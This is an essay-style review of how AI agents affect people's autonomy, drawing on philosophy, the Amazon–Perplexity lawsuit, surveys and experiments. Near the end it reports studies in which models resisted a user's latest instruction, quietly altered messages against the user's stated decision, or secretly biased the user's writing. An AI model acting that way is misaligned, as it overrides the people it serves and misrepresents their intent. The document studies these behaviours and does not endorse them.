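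People do not necessarily object to the kinds of influence that reduce their control most. *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025) reports a field study of how 305 participants responded to assistants with varying degrees of initiative in 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism, which steers people but leaves them the choice. They consistently resisted fully autonomous actions, even though they did not always see those actions as reducing their autonomy.

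That resistance may have other causes. A person can dislike software that pays bills unasked because she expects mistakes, without feeling that it governs her life. It may not govern her life, since a machine can be highly autonomous without reducing a person's autonomy. The acceptance of soft paternalism is more troubling for the hotel case, because if people object mainly to an agent acting alone, a firm can satisfy them by adding an "approve" button without changing its ranking. But acceptance does not prove that anyone was misled. Many people would welcome a reminder to take their medicine no matter how long they thought about it.

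### Koralus's dilemma

Koralus thinks that people who live with AI risk losing either agency or autonomy. The number and difficulty of decisions will overwhelm them if they try to handle every one themselves, and they will lose agency, the ability to act effectively. But if they leave the decisions to systems that frame their options, they will lose autonomy, because their own priorities will no longer determine where they end up. He calls this loss of autonomy "autocomplete for life".

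Nudging once seemed promising because it offered a way to improve people's choices without coercion. Its best-known defender, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argues that nudges are inevitable because every choice is framed in some way. He counts even a romantic moon as part of a choice's architecture. Koralus replies that a frame need not have an architect. Many old towns grew without a planner, and calling their layout "urban planning" would blur the difference between them and towns that somebody designed. He also doubts that framing is as powerful as its reputation suggests, citing an analysis that found no evidence that nudging works after correcting for publication bias.

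Koralus's main objections concern AI. Sunstein suggests that AI could personalise nudges, so that a warning about sugar reaches only those it would help. Koralus argues that if everyone sees different nudges, the public has no shared nudge to examine or complain about. A woman who sees three expensive hotels cannot tell that her cousin, with the same agent, saw three cheap ones. A general notice that an agent "may contain nudges" would be of little use, much like a cookie banner.

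He also worries that agents could limit what people learn. Markets and science correct their mistakes because many people try different things and respond to the results. An agent with a fixed model of what guests want would hide the options it ranks low, so its users would seldom find out that the model was wrong. People also discover some of their values by making choices. The woman may know that she likes shabby seaside hotels only because she once had to pick one.

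Koralus proposes that agents should prompt inquiry as a good philosophy tutor does. The tutor makes sure the student has faced the questions that matter and can answer them, rather than trying to win the student over. Koralus says a judgement is in "erotetic equilibrium" (from the Greek for questioning) when it would survive an appropriate range of questions. People need not ask all of these questions, which would be paralysing, but they should respond to them when they come up. A question from anyone can therefore change a person's mind and leave the new view fully their own.

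His example of failure is a hungry man choosing dinner on a delivery app. Left alone, he picks fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, as he would after long reflection. But a banner showing what is popular that day makes him afraid of missing out, and he orders something he would not have chosen on reflection. He still has every option, but he has lost a reliable shortcut to his own considered choice.

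An agent following Koralus might ask the woman choosing a hotel for the wedding, "Would you still want this hotel if your mother were staying there?" The question takes ten seconds and could improve her choice by her own standards. It also gives her back some control over the criteria.

But an agent can also manipulate people by asking questions, as Koralus acknowledges. Suppose the agent asks, "Would you feel safe walking back from there at night?" only about hotels that pay no commission. The question is sensible and the woman answers it honestly, but whoever chose the questions has largely determined which hotel she picks. Koralus responds that the agent must itself seek the truth and support the user's own inquiry. That is the right requirement, but a user cannot see what developers trained an agent to aim at, so she still has to trust them.

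The proposal also takes up users' attention. Koralus wants agents to keep the mental burden low, but a woman who delegated the hotel booking to avoid thinking about it may not want a tutorial, and too many questions would bring back approval fatigue. Prompting inquiry suits the speech better than the seat reservation. As an early sign that such systems are possible, Koralus cites an experiment in which conversations with AI durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. But the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, so the result is better evidence for his claim that AI can change minds than for his hope that it can do so without pushing a conclusion.

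His most practical demands concern ownership. He wants users to control how their agents are configured, have strong privacy, and be able to choose among competing agents. Even an agent that met all these demands would be of limited use if shops refused to deal with it.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity have been in court over that issue since November 2025. When a user asks the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity chose not to have the assistant send a standard piece of identifying text that would have let Amazon block it.

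Amazon says companies that offer to buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a seller's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. In its letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) added that an earlier Perplexity service had risked making returns hard for customers. According to Amazon, Perplexity had agreed to stop using agents in the store until the two companies reached terms, but then changed course. Amazon also told the court that Comet created security risks and might not choose the best price or delivery method.

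MediaPost's *Amazon To Perplexity Agents* reports that Perplexity answered that its agent acts for a human user with the user's permission. Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address at checkout without Apple being considered the shop's visitor. It also accused Amazon of bullying and of protecting its advertising.

In March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's store, finding that Perplexity had probably broken a federal computer-hacking law. An appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted the ban on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that the law applies to people and companies that enter a computer, and that the assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so it was the user who "accessed" Amazon, with the assistant's help. Smith added that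 Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, and that a ban would impair consumer choice.

The ruling is narrow. Smith left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, or under the same law if the company turned out to exercise more control. He also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Most importantly, the court decided who visits the site but not who chooses the products. A user can legally be the visitor while a model on Perplexity's servers determines what she buys.

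Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint, which accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and, according to Constantin, relied on contract law instead of hacking law. At a hearing in November the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). On 1 December the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon proceed with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

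Amazon has a fair point about openness, because a shop that does not know it is dealing with software cannot easily prevent fraud or correct a mistaken order. But a shop can turn away an agent that identifies itself, and Amazon has its own shopping agents to offer instead. The comparison with food delivery gives Amazon limited support. A delivery app is a business that lists restaurants, but as long as Comet works for the user alone, it is more like an executive's secretary, who needs no restaurant's permission to order his lunch. The more Comet's developer earns from sellers or steers users towards particular shops, the more Comet resembles a delivery app and the stronger Amazon's case becomes.

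### Blaming the agent

In court, Perplexity called its assistant "mere computer software" with no intent beyond what the user directs. In a blog post quoted by TipRanks, however, it wrote that software used to be a tool like a wrench and is now "also becoming labor: an assistant, an employee, an agent". A firm that can switch between these descriptions can take credit for the assistant's successes while blaming users for its failures.

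*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), by Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham, describes a wrong that firms risk committing when they influence an agent's choices. A party launders its agency when it uses a technology or process to obscure its own responsibility, and so keeps others from demanding an explanation. The paper's examples include Facebook's automated advertising suggestions and software that evaluates schoolteachers.

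1. The party attributes some morally relevant quality, such as neutrality or reliability, to a system.
2. Doing so obscures the party's own part in the outcome.
3. The party is in fact responsible, given its part in the outcome, its abilities and its role.
4. As a result, people do not hold it to account as they otherwise would.

Suppose the agent books the woman a $600 suite at a hotel that pays its developer commission. She complains, and the developer replies that "the AI selected the option it judged best for you". The developer is responsible because it made the agreement with the hotel and could have trained or configured the agent differently. Its reply launders that responsibility by presenting the agent as a neutral judge and leaving out the commission, which works if she gives up and blames the AI.

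A developer can name its agent as the cause of a mistake and still take responsibility for its own part. If the agent misread a price when making a booking, the developer might say so, explain that its own testing had missed the fault, and refund the money. Another developer might blame the agent to avoid answering for what the developer itself did. Floridi and Sanders would call the agent accountable in both cases, as the source of the booking.

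Firms can also object, correctly, that nobody can predict everything a language model will do. This may reduce their blame for a strange, isolated error. But it is a poor excuse for a pattern that benefits the firm, because developers know who pays them and can test for such patterns before release.

Companies can also shift responsibility to the user. A company may say that the woman approved the booking, although it designed a screen that few people read properly. Perplexity's argument in court was not laundering, because the company made it openly and Amazon could contest it. Users can also launder agency with one another, as the woman would to a small degree if she told her cousin that the agent turned down his invitation but left out that she had let it answer her relatives for months without checking.

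European law restricts companies more than their customer service staff might suggest. Rida points out that product liability law now expressly covers software and AI. The EU's Digital Services Act also bans deceptive interfaces that materially impair a user's free and informed choice.

### Should agents be loyal?

Rules about blame apply after something has gone wrong, but some lawyers would rather impose a duty beforehand. A solicitor, for example, must put a client's interests before her own, keep the client's secrets and avoid conflicts of interest. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the American legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed similar duties for online companies that hold people's data. The case for applying them to personal agents is stronger, because an agent spends its user's money and speaks in her name. Since software cannot owe anyone a legal duty,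 the duty would fall on the developer. Rida likewise wants the law to examine whether an agent is designed to be loyal to its user and how the professionals behind it conduct themselves.

For the wedding trip, loyalty would rule out taking secret commissions or favoring the developer's own booking service. It would also bar the developer from using what it learned from the clinic's letter to sell her something else.

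Lina Khan and David Pozen argued against Balkin in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users. A law firm is paid by the clients it is loyal to, but the developer of a free AI agent has to make money elsewhere. A strict duty of loyalty to users might therefore force developers to charge them, and those who could not pay might end up with a worse agent or none.

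It is also unclear what loyalty requires when a person's instructions conflict with her interests. If the woman tells her agent to book the most expensive suite in town a week after she missed a rent payment, the agent could follow her instructions, or it could protect her welfare by refusing, which would be paternalistic. Lawyers mostly advise the client and then do as she says, unless the law forbids it. An agent could likewise mention the rent once and then book the room.

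Loyalty to the user can harm other people. The agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list was serving its user too eagerly. Lawyers owe duties to the court as well as to their clients, and may not forge a document to help a client. A duty of loyalty for agents would need similar limits.

Lawyers can sometimes act despite a conflict of interest if the client gives informed consent. If developers could do the same, they would probably ask for it in their terms of service, and most users would agree with one click. A ban on commissions that depend on which hotel the agent chooses would be cruder but harder to evade.

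Disloyalty is hard to prove from a single booking because the agent can usually give a plausible reason for its choice. An auditor could detect it more easily by sending the same request hundreds of times, changing only which hotel pays commission, and counting how often the recommendation changes. Allouah and colleagues used this kind of randomised test on prices and labels. Testing for the effect of payments would require developers to disclose their commercial agreements to the auditor, and few are likely to do that unless the law compels them.

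## Which decisions people should keep, and what long use does to them

A user might have good reason not to let an agent decide everything, even if an audit showed that it took no commissions and served only her. The woman going to the wedding, for example, may want to answer her sister about the speech herself, even if her agent can accurately predict what she would say. Some philosophers think that certain decisions lose part of their worth when anyone else makes them, however well. Others worry more about what years of delegating do to a person than about any single decision.

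### Acts that need the person

An apology is the clearest case of something people should decide for themselves, because its value depends on the sender's regret, whereas a refund is worth the same whoever sends it. Suppose a woman's agent notices that her cousin is offended by a refusal it sent him, and writes to say how sorry she is before she knows anything about it. The cousin has received the words of an apology from someone who does not yet regret anything, and better wording would not help.

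Ending a relationship is similar, because the other person can reasonably expect some attention from the one who is leaving. A medical decision is personal for a different reason. When the woman decides whether to have her knee operation, she weighs the pain against weeks of recovery, and only she can settle how much dancing in June matters to her. A doctor who knows her priorities could still apply them on her behalf, as many patients ask, but could not feel sorry in her place.

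In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, Danaher (2018) uses the philosopher Michael Sandel's example of a best man who has somebody else write his speech. The guests may enjoy it, but this seems disrespectful to the groom. Danaher also discusses Evan Selinger's criticism of apps that automatically send affectionate texts to a partner, such as BroApp, which promised men more time with their friends. Selinger argues that some messages are valuable because the sender is consciously thinking of the recipient, and an app removes that attention.

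Danaher considers this close to an objection in principle, but a narrow one. A text confirming a safe arrival is useful for its information. Someone can also write loving messages on Monday, have an assistant send them during the week, and still mean them. He adds that people often answer "I love you" without thinking. If inattention spoils a message, it should spoil a habitual reply as much as an automated one. He calls this difficulty the paradox of internal automaticity.

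He allows that one way out is to accept that unthinking replies are worth less too. That seems right, since the sister probably wouldn't value an absent-minded yes very much. But a person who answers out of habit was at least in the conversation and usually knows afterwards what she said, whereas if her agent answered, she may not learn of the promise until her sister thanks her for it.

People can still delegate some of the work. The woman could decide to apologise, ask the agent for a draft, change two sentences and send it. She might feel less attached to the result. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites research that found people feel less ownership of text that AI has written for them. But the regret and the decision to express it would still be hers.

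### Valente's four tests

Stefano Valente offers a more general way to identify such decisions in *The Interposition Problem* (2026), published on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site where the public can post. He wrote as an individual, so the proposal has no official standing. His main example is a user who tells an agent to handle her inbox for the week. The agent judges one message urgent and sends a reply committing her to a meeting. Although she had authorised it to handle her inbox, the agent made the decision to meet.

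Valente would judge each action by four properties.

- **Reversibility:** whether anyone can undo it.
- **Size of consequence:** how much it affects the user's interests.
- **Bearing on identity:** whether it expresses, or helps to make up, who she is.
- **Time for review:** whether a person has time to consider it properly before it takes effect.

An agent may carry out minor actions alone but needs the user's explicit approval for more important ones. Where the boundary falls should depend on the subject, how much attention the user has available and how much the agent has already done by itself. Valente also identifies a "non-delegable core" of actions that are both completely irreversible and closely tied to identity. He would not let an agent perform these alone even if the user consented.

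The tests clearly separate two messages to the sister.

| Test | "I arrive on Friday at six" | "Yes, I'll give a speech" |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | She can send a correction | She can withdraw, but her sister may already have told the family |
| Size of consequence | Somebody waits at the station | Several evenings of writing, then a performance in front of everyone she is related to |
| Bearing on identity | Almost none | Considerable, since she wishes she did not always say yes to her sister |
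| Time for review | Perhaps an hour | Weeks |

The agent can send the first message without asking but should ask about the second, especially as there is plenty of time. The speech still falls outside the core because she could withdraw. A message telling her sister that she never wanted to see her again would probably fall inside it, because her sister could not unread it even if she forgave it.

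The tests are less helpful when they disagree. Buying a non-refundable seat reservation, for example, is irreversible but hardly matters. Identity is the hardest property to judge from outside, since an agent that reads only the latest email cannot tell a routine family favour from one that has been a source of resentment for ten years. An agent that has read all ten years of email might do better, but it would intrude considerably on her privacy. Somebody would have to list the sensitive kinds of message in advance, and the woman knows best what to include.

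### A legal minimum that overrides consent

Valente wants EU law to prohibit agents from taking four kinds of action alone: irrevocable payments above a limit the user chooses, legal and contractual commitments, irreversible medical decisions, and public statements with legal or serious reputational consequences. Countries and regulators could add to the list, and users could extend it for themselves. In a reply to a reader, he also includes creating further agents, because the user would become responsible for actions she could neither foresee nor trace.

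This list fits his own argument poorly. Starting or ending an important relationship is his leading example of a decision people should keep, but the legal minimum omits it. The agent could lawfully send the cruel message to the sister without the woman's approval, but it would need her approval for every hotel booking, because a booking is a contract. Valente presumably has bigger contracts in mind, but he sets a threshold only for payments. Since the user chooses that threshold, she could avoid the rule by setting it at a million euros.

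A more basic objection is that the ban is paternalistic, because it would stop competent adults from making arrangements they understand and want. Suppose a woman has left a violent partner and tells her agent to answer anything he writes with a prepared refusal, so that she never has to read his messages. Few decisions matter more to who she is. If the law made her approve each reply, she would have to keep dealing with him and would have less control over her life.

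The ban still lets people use an agent to advise them, write drafts and send what they have approved. The law already requires personal involvement in some acts. In England, a person making a will normally has to sign it in front of two witnesses, and few people take this as an insult to their judgement. The formality guards against forgery and haste, since the person who made the will cannot explain it after they die.

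Some rules would be easier to justify as protection for other people. The sister never agreed to correspond with software, so a rule protecting her would not be paternalistic towards the woman. But if the sister mainly needs to know who made the decision, the agent could label its messages, which would restrict the woman much less than a ban.

A strong default would meet most of these concerns. The agent would have to ask before acting in the sensitive categories unless the user had specifically authorised that kind of action beforehand, as the woman with the violent partner did. The weakness is in how companies would obtain that authorisation. Valente warns of approval screens that make refusing so awkward that the agent has in effect decided. He proposes testing products for this before sale by checking whether users approve almost instantly and almost never choose another option. If products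 kept failing such tests, the case for a ban would be stronger, because the consent that a ban would override would not mean much.

### What people say they would hand over

People's preferences give better support for a default than for a fixed list. Sarah Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 adults in the United States for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* between April and July 2026, recruiting them through personal networks and the survey platform Prolific. All had used AI before. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, and each participant judged one randomly chosen scenario from each area, for 2,601 judgements in total. The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Answers ran from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

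Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest, at 1.51. Medicine, creative work and professional support averaged just under 2. People disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show.

| Area | Average (0 to 4) | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
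| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

The number of people who would keep every financial decision for themselves was nearly equal to the number who would hand them all to an AI agent. A law that set the same limit on delegation for everyone would frustrate many of them.

The result for communication is awkward for Selinger. Communication came second with an average of 2.37, and in 25.3% of answers people would have given the AI the whole task, a larger share than in any other area. This suggests that most of what people write to one another is more like a message giving an arrival time than like a speech. It does not show that people would delegate an apology, because the average covers very different kinds of messages.

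Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of wanting it to do more. People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted it to do less, though this effect was much smaller. Once the analysis accounted for such factors, a task's importance for someone's long-term well-being or identity did not predict how much they wanted the AI to do. This is some evidence against Valente's third test as a description of how people choose, though the test could still be sound as a guide to which decisions they ought to keep.

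The researchers conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One participant wanted the AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Yet people explicitly kept a right to review, approve or overrule in only 8.8% of the written answers that the researchers could classify. They asked for help or collaboration in 66.2%, but such requests don't show that they wanted the final say.

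The participants were imagining these agents rather than using them. Nearly 62% had a positive view of AI, so the sample probably leans towards delegation. Each participant answered only once, so the study cannot show whether someone who delegates her travel arrangements this year will delegate more next year.

### Danaher on lost skills and lost independence

Danaher examined the fear that using assistants gradually weakens people's ability to think. In 1911 the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead compared thinking to cavalry charges, which an army can make only a few times and should save for decisive moments. By that reasoning, an assistant that takes over trivial thinking would leave people more capacity for what matters. The technology writer Nicholas Carr replies that people who stop making the effort to think lose the ability to do it, even when it matters.

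Carr cites an experiment by Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues in which people worked on puzzles about getting missionaries across a river without cannibals eating them. One group had a program that showed which moves were allowed, and the other had no hints. The group with hints was faster at first, but the group without them ended up solving the puzzles more efficiently and remembered the solution better eight months later.

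Danaher accepts that people probably get worse at tasks they hand over, but denies that this is always a loss. He uses himself as an example. He was bad at budgeting and hated it, and when his bank began sorting his spending automatically, he stopped keeping track in his head and saved more money. He also cites research on scarcity, which found that people short of money or time have less attention for everything else. For them, help with routine tasks could free the mental capacity they need to improve their situation.

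He advises people to avoid assistance when a task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability is likely to spread to other tasks, and the practical gain is small. People should also consider what happens if the assistant becomes unavailable. The woman would lose little by forgetting how to compare cancellation terms. Her mother, who takes pride in planning the family's trips, might lose something she values even if every trip went smoothly.

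Danaher uses three conditions for autonomy from the philosopher Joseph Raz: a choice needs reasons the person can understand, an adequate range of options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. Assistants can help with the range of options by shortening an unmanageable list. A person who follows advice she cannot explain may still have a reason she understands for relying on the adviser. Danaher takes manipulation more seriously, but points out that nobody's preferences are wholly self-made, and that the Church shaped people's options in Europe for centuries. He warns against a "narrative of helplessness", since people can still ignore an assistant or stop using it.

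His reassurance is weaker for agents than for the assistants of 2018. He assumed the software mostly makes recommendations and people choose whether to follow them. When an agent declines an invitation by itself, the woman has no recommendation to ignore. He also says people are the best judges of whether a choice has made them happy. They may be, but years of assistance could change the standard they use.

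### Autonomy in one part of life

Buijsman and colleagues make this change in standards one of their two main concerns. They define domain-specific autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself within a particular area of skill or activity, such as medicine, investing or, in the woman's case, relations with her family. It consists of skilled competence, which is the ability to make informed judgements in that area, and authentic value-formation, which is the ability to develop values there that are really one's own.

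Competence includes knowing when to doubt a tool. A shovel that is about to break looks and feels damaged, and pilots learn what each warning light means. An AI system often gives wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so its users cannot tell when to check. If they also lose practice, they become worse at the task and less confident in overruling the system. This harms their autonomy even if they still want the same things.

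Values are harder to protect. They change throughout life, and not every change is a loss of autonomy. Buijsman and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, the person must be able to become aware of the change, because otherwise she cannot ask whether it suits her. Suppose the woman's agent has drafted brisk, businesslike replies to her relatives for three years, and she now finds long family letters tiresome. She might approve of this change if she noticed it, but if she cannot notice it, her contentment with the drafts is poor evidence that the new taste is her own.

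They make four kinds of design proposal, which could apply to her agent as follows.

- **Warnings.** The system tells people when a case is unlike those it learned from. The agent might flag that it has never handled a quarrel over a guest list.
- **Separate tasks.** People do complete tasks of their own and do not spend their time correcting the machine. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, a radiologist and an AI system examined images independently, and the doctor kept practising the whole skill. The woman could write to her relatives while the agent handled hotels.
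- **Practice.** People regularly do the work unaided, as pilots do in training.
- **Friction and adaptation.** The system sometimes slows people down so that they reflect on their values, and it adjusts to those values so that they do not adjust to its own.

Buijsman and colleagues admit that much of this still needs testing. They write about systems that advise skilled people, often at work, where an employer can schedule practice days. At home, hardly anyone will book trains by hand just to stay in practice. They also concede that some losses of skill are harmless. A programmer who can no longer code alone may be better off if she produces better software with help, just as most people do fine without mental arithmetic.

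### Evidence on skills and opinions

The evidence that people lose skills comes mostly from tools that advise or assist them. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish clinics that had introduced software for spotting polyps during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The fall is consistent with experienced professionals losing skill, but the study only compared the periods before and after, so changes in workload or patients may explain part of it.

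Learners may be at greater risk, because they have no skill to fall back on. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz shortly afterwards, against 67% for those without. The damage apparently depended on how people used the assistant, since those who mainly asked it for explanations did considerably better than those who let it write the code.

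Two surveys from 2025 give weaker support. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* cites one in which knowledge workers who had more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. Buijsman and colleagues cite another that links AI use to weaker critical thinking. These surveys cannot show which came first, and people who already think less critically may be more drawn to AI.

Using an assistant can also shift people's opinions. In an experiment described by Buijsman and colleagues, people wrote about whether social media is good for society, using an assistant that secretly favoured one side. Both their texts and the views they gave afterwards leaned towards that side. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their own opinion, and 30% when it contradicted it. This fits the worry that people's values can change without their noticing, but participants gave their views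 only minutes after writing, and the shift may not last.

### Assistants that hold people to their past

An agent could also undermine a person's values by following her old ones too closely. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied assistants that put what they have learned about a user ahead of her latest instruction. In one set of tests, six models each spent ten rounds helping a simulated executive think through the removal of an employee, Alex. The executive then asked for a message that went against the conversation, such as an offer to take Alex back. GPT-5.5 wrote the message in all 45 runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only 4 and usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider instead. When the same requests came without any earlier conversation, all five models tested wrote the message every time.

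Some of this resistance is defensible. A sudden reversal would also surprise a human adviser who had spent an hour discussing Alex, and Yang did not test what happens when the user gives a reason. Changing the message without saying so is harder to defend. Of the 197 messages the models supplied, 36% contained changes nobody had requested, such as added apologies. In a second scenario, a founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 runs produced an email that said so. Another 36 produced an email saying that the plan to sell shares to the public was merely paused or delayed.

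Yang then tested how people respond in an online experiment. The 360 adults who took part played an investor who first wrote a letter supporting a start-up and later decided to withdraw. They asked an assistant, whose replies Yang had scripted, for a letter cancelling the investment. In one version, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment and didn't point out the change. Although the whole text was on the screen, 45 of the 60 people in that group sent the letter. They rated the assistant as no more inclined to question them than one that had followed the request.

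The figure of 45 overstates the harm, because 34 of those people said afterwards that they wanted to suspend the investment. Even among people whose assistant obeyed, 43% ended up preferring suspension, perhaps because the money was imaginary and nobody felt strongly about it. The other 11 of the 45 are more worrying, because they sent a letter suspending the investment and then said they wanted to cancel.

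The danger for the woman comes when she finally decides to refuse the speech. An agent that has read ten years of her agreeable emails might write, "I'd love to, but let's talk nearer the day." She skims it, takes it for a polite refusal and approves it, and her sister puts her on the programme. The result also complicates the proposal that systems should adapt to their users' values. An agent that adapts closely to how she has behaved in the past may make it harder for her to change, unless it treats what it has learned as a guess that her latest instruction can overrule.

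### How long the studies followed people

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), the largest study of real use, concerns chat. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for signs that a conversation might distort a person's picture of reality, lead them to make value judgements that were not their own, or prompt them to act against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common on personal subjects such as relationships. In some of these cases, Claude wrote an entire personal message and the user appeared to send it word for word.

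The study measured the potential for such harm because the researchers could not see what happened in people's lives. Signs of this potential became more frequent over time, but the increase might reflect a change in who used Claude or what they asked about, so it does not show that the same people became more dependent.

| Study | What people used | How long it followed them |
|---|---|---|
| Van Nimwegen and colleagues | A puzzle program with hints | Eight months, with one later test |
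| Budzyń and colleagues | Polyp-detection software | Three months before its introduction and three months after |
| Shen and Tamkin | A coding assistant | One session |
| Yang, experiment with people | A scripted chat assistant | One session, typically about 16 minutes |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude, in chat | Separate conversations |

None of these studies followed people who let an agent run part of their private lives. The study with the longest follow-up used the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Evidence from chat may understate the effect of agents, because a chat user reads the answer and decides what to do with it. It could also overstate the effect, since an agent that only books trains may have less influence on someone's values than a chatbot she confides in every night.

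Satisfaction ratings would not show whether long use of an agent erodes people's autonomy. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. To detect erosion, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, occasionally ask them to manage without the agent, and compare them with similar people who had never used one. They would also need to record what each person cared about at the start, because someone whose values had shifted unnoticed could not tell them later.
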